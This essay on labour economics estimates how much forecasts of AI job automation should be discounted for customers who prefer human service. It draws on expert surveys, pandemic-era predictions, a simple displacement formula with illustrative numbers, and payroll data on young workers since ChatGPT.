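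Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasting what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. In their rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Even then, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, or around 10 million jobs, about 6% of current American employment. The economists' forecasts for 2050 vary widely, from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

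These respondents had read a reminder that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. If machines can do more than half of all tasks and only 6% of jobs disappear, the forecasters must think that people will keep most of the work or that those who lose it will find other work. That allowance is already much larger than the cases in classrooms, clinics and taxis could support, so anyone who thinks 10 million is still too many needs a different argument.

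### Dates for full automation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Its instructions excluded customers' preferences, so those dates need no discount if respondents followed the instructions, but they may not have. Others in the same survey answered a nearly identical question about every task instead of every occupation, and their 50% date was 2047. One explanation the researchers offer for the gap of almost 70 years is that some people predicted when firms would adopt the machines. If so, the 2116 date already reflects customers' preferences to an unknown extent.

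*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same mistake when it says the 2116 estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. The survey's wording was "Think feasibility, not adoption". A reader who relies on the review could wrongly conclude that AI researchers predicted people would keep most jobs for another 90 years.

The survey took place in autumn 2023, and newer forecasts cover only non-physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 and, if it does, put the most likely midpoint at 2050. To count as AGI, a system has to beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. But it can still count as AGI if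 it costs up to five times as much as the human, and at that price few employers would replace anyone, whatever their customers preferred.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, using a definition that requires machines to be better, faster and cheaper than people at most cognitive work. Every forecaster who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The definition doesn't take customers' preferences into account.

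### What forecasters expected in 2020

In July 2020, Autor and Reynolds wrote in *The Nature of Work after the COVID Crisis* that many more people would almost certainly work from home after the pandemic, and they were right. They also argued that if video calls replaced much office time and business travel, demand would fall steeply for cleaners, hotel and restaurant staff, taxi drivers and others who serve people away from home. Such services accounted for one in four American jobs. Autor told Quartz there was "no reason to think we will quickly rebound".

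The lowest-paid workers instead got unusually large pay rises. Autor himself helped document this in *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023), which found rapid wage growth among young workers without a college education, especially those who changed employers. According to the paper, the gains at the bottom reversed about a third of the previous four decades' growth in the gap between high and low wages. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* reports that most of that reversal had lasted until November 2025, although real wages at the bottom grew little that year.

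The forecast was right about remote work but wrong about what it would do to low-paid workers as a group. That error isn't strong evidence that customers wanted human service, because wages also rise when workers are scarce, and Autor and colleagues find that low-paid workers had become more willing to leave for a better employer. Demand may also have moved with the customers, since someone who stops buying lunch near the office can buy it near home. A forecast that counts only the jobs that depend on an old arrangement misses that spending.

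Autor and Reynolds also predicted that firms would not "entirely unlearn the labor-saving methods" they had adopted in the emergency, and that shops and restaurants would run with fewer staff. They were partly right. Online shopping now exceeds its pandemic peak and there are fewer cashiers, but some chains have removed self-checkouts and Starbucks has hired more baristas. Autor and Reynolds expected a surplus of workers to weaken the incentive to automate for a while, but employers faced a shortage, which should have strengthened that incentive. This makes it a little more impressive that so many waiting jobs have survived.

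In May 2020, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that about a fifth of American spending on outpatient, office and home health care could move online. Only about 5% of Medicare's outpatient visits are now remote. The two figures measure different things, and McKinsey was describing what was possible, but as a forecast its estimate would have been far too high overall, though far too low for mental health, where more than 40% of Medicare claims were still remote in 2021–23. Cutting the estimate by the same percentage for every kind of medicine would have made the mental health forecast even worse.

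### A formula for the discount

The discount therefore has to vary by occupation. A simple formula for the share of human work that machines displace is

displaced share = sum over occupations of w × a × (1 − h).

Here w is the occupation's share of employment, a is the share of its work that machines can do, and h is the share of demand that stays with people at the current price gap between human and machine work. Ignoring customers' preferences amounts to setting h to zero.

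The numbers in this example are invented. Machines can do everything, so a is 1 throughout.

| Invented group of occupations | w | a | h | Displaced share of all work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care and teaching | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Shops, restaurants and helplines | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Offices, factories and warehouses | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| All work | 1.0 | | | 82% |

Half of the demand for care and teaching stays with people, but most people in this economy work in other jobs, so the forecast share of work displaced by machines falls only from 100% to 82%.

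The discount is smaller still when machines can't yet do everything. If a is 0.2 for care and teaching, 0.6 for shops, restaurants and helplines, and 0.9 for the rest, a forecast that ignored customers would put displacement at 60%, while the formula puts it at about 55%. The discount shrinks from 18 points to 5 because the work people most want from other people is also the work machines are worst at. So customers' tastes matter most to forecasts of total automation and much less to forecasts for the next few years.

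### Why h changes

Arizona State students' answers show how h can depend on price. At equal prices, a third of them preferred remote teaching, so at most two thirds of demand would have stayed in the classroom. If classroom teaching had cost $2,700 a year more, only about a tenth would have stayed. Nobody has estimated how price affects the choice between a human lecturer and software.

To see what might happen as machines get cheaper, suppose a human tutor charges $40 an hour, and the extra amount families would pay for a human is spread evenly from $0 to $50.

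| Price of the machine tutor per hour | Price gap | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $35 | $5 | 0.9 |
| $20 | $20 | 0.6 |
| Free | $40 | 0.2 |

A survey at the first price would suggest that tutors were at little risk. Once the machine is free, the price gap can widen only if human tutors raise their fees. They might well have to if wages elsewhere rise, but richer families would also be willing to pay more, so h could then move either way.

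Quality matters as well as price. Friis and Riley found much more support for automation when people imagined a machine that was both better and cheaper. In San Francisco, some passengers pay extra to avoid a driver, so for them h would be zero even if both rides cost the same.

The formula also assumes that customers decide whether a human does the work. Where a company decides, as on a helpline, the h that affects jobs can be lower than the h found by surveying callers. A law can have the opposite effect, as in Illinois, where a ban on AI therapy keeps h at 1 for therapy offered legally, whatever patients prefer.

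### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is new demand. In the first example, people keep 18% of the original work. If customers used some of their savings to buy 50% more human care, teaching and service, human work would rise to 27% of its old level. To employ everyone for their old hours, human work would have to grow more than fivefold from that 18% (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). That could happen over a long period of rising incomes, but the models of labour's share of income don't guarantee it.

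Cheaper services can also create work in the same occupation. If AI does half of a solicitor's tasks and the price of a will falls, more people may make wills, and the solicitor may be as busy as before with the remaining tasks. Korinek and colleagues allow for new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, by adding back a fraction of the work it takes over. The formula above has no such term, so it overstates job losses in occupations where demand responds strongly to price.

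Some omissions make the estimate too optimistic. Wages may fall for people who keep their jobs, because displaced workers will compete for the same work. Automating one occupation can also reduce the work available in another. For example, a manager has less to do once software replaces the people she manages.

### Where the discount is large

The values of h below are rough judgements rather than measurements, and they describe a future in which a machine does the work well at perhaps half the price.

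| Work | Plausible h | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live sport, concerts, worship | 0.8 or more | The human is the product, as in chess |
| Childcare and therapy | 0.3 to 0.7 | Strong objections to machines, but many people already confide in chatbots |
| School teaching | 0.2 to 0.5 | Children ignore software without an adult, who need not be a teacher |
| Table service and hotels | 0.2 to 0.5 | Customers pay for service on some occasions and avoid it on most |
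| Routine medicine | 0.1 to 0.3 | Many patients mainly want an examination or a prescription |
| Tills, fast food and simple helpline queries | 0 to 0.1 | Customers mostly want speed and a correct answer |
| Taxis, delivery and office work that customers don't see | About 0 | Few people would pay extra for a human |

The first row has the largest discount but very few jobs, so most of the overall discount must come from care, teaching and hospitality. Imas counts three in ten American workers in sectors of this kind. If h averaged 0.5 for those workers and zero for everyone else, a forecast of total automation would fall by 15 percentage points, or by 6 if h averaged 0.2 for them instead.

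A forecast that machines will do all paid work should therefore come down by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points if it ignores customers' tastes. The lower end of that range becomes more likely as machines get cheaper. For exposure estimates, the discount is at most a few points, and close to zero where the raters already excluded human interaction. It is about zero for Amodei's warning, for the dates at which machines could do the work, and for job forecasts that already take into account how people will react.

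### Employment since ChatGPT

Payroll records are a first check on these judgements. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

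Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and mostly in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping workers with them.

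Customers' tastes probably explain little of this. Software development is highly exposed, and users rarely know or care who wrote the code, so h should be near zero there. If employment in the most exposed occupations grew anyway, the likelier reasons are that AI couldn't yet do enough of the work, that firms were slow to use it, or that demand for the work was growing. Today's stable employment is therefore weak evidence that customers insist on dealing with humans.

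Employment in customer service supports the same conclusion. Employment of young workers there has fallen while employment of older ones has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford. A caller who wants a human should be about as happy with a 24-year-old as with a 45-year-old, so a taste for human contact can't explain the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge from experience.

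They also warn that their figures don't prove AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. The data are also weak for measuring h, because they leave out part-time workers and include too few people in shops, hotels and restaurants, where many jobs might depend on customers preferring human service.

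The figures are more useful for judging Amodei's forecast. Young people in exposed occupations are a reasonable stand-in for entry-level office staff, and their employment fell by 11% in 43 months. At that pace, it would be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030, less than half of the fall Amodei warned about. AI is improving quickly and the gap is widening, so the pace may well increase. But the slow decline so far is a better reason to doubt the forecast than customers' stated preference for talking to a person.

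A cleaner test of customers' tastes would compare occupations that AI can do equally well but that involve different amounts of human contact, such as tutoring and proofreading. If AI became much cheaper than human tutors and proofreaders but only the proofreaders lost work, that would be good evidence of a high h for tutors.
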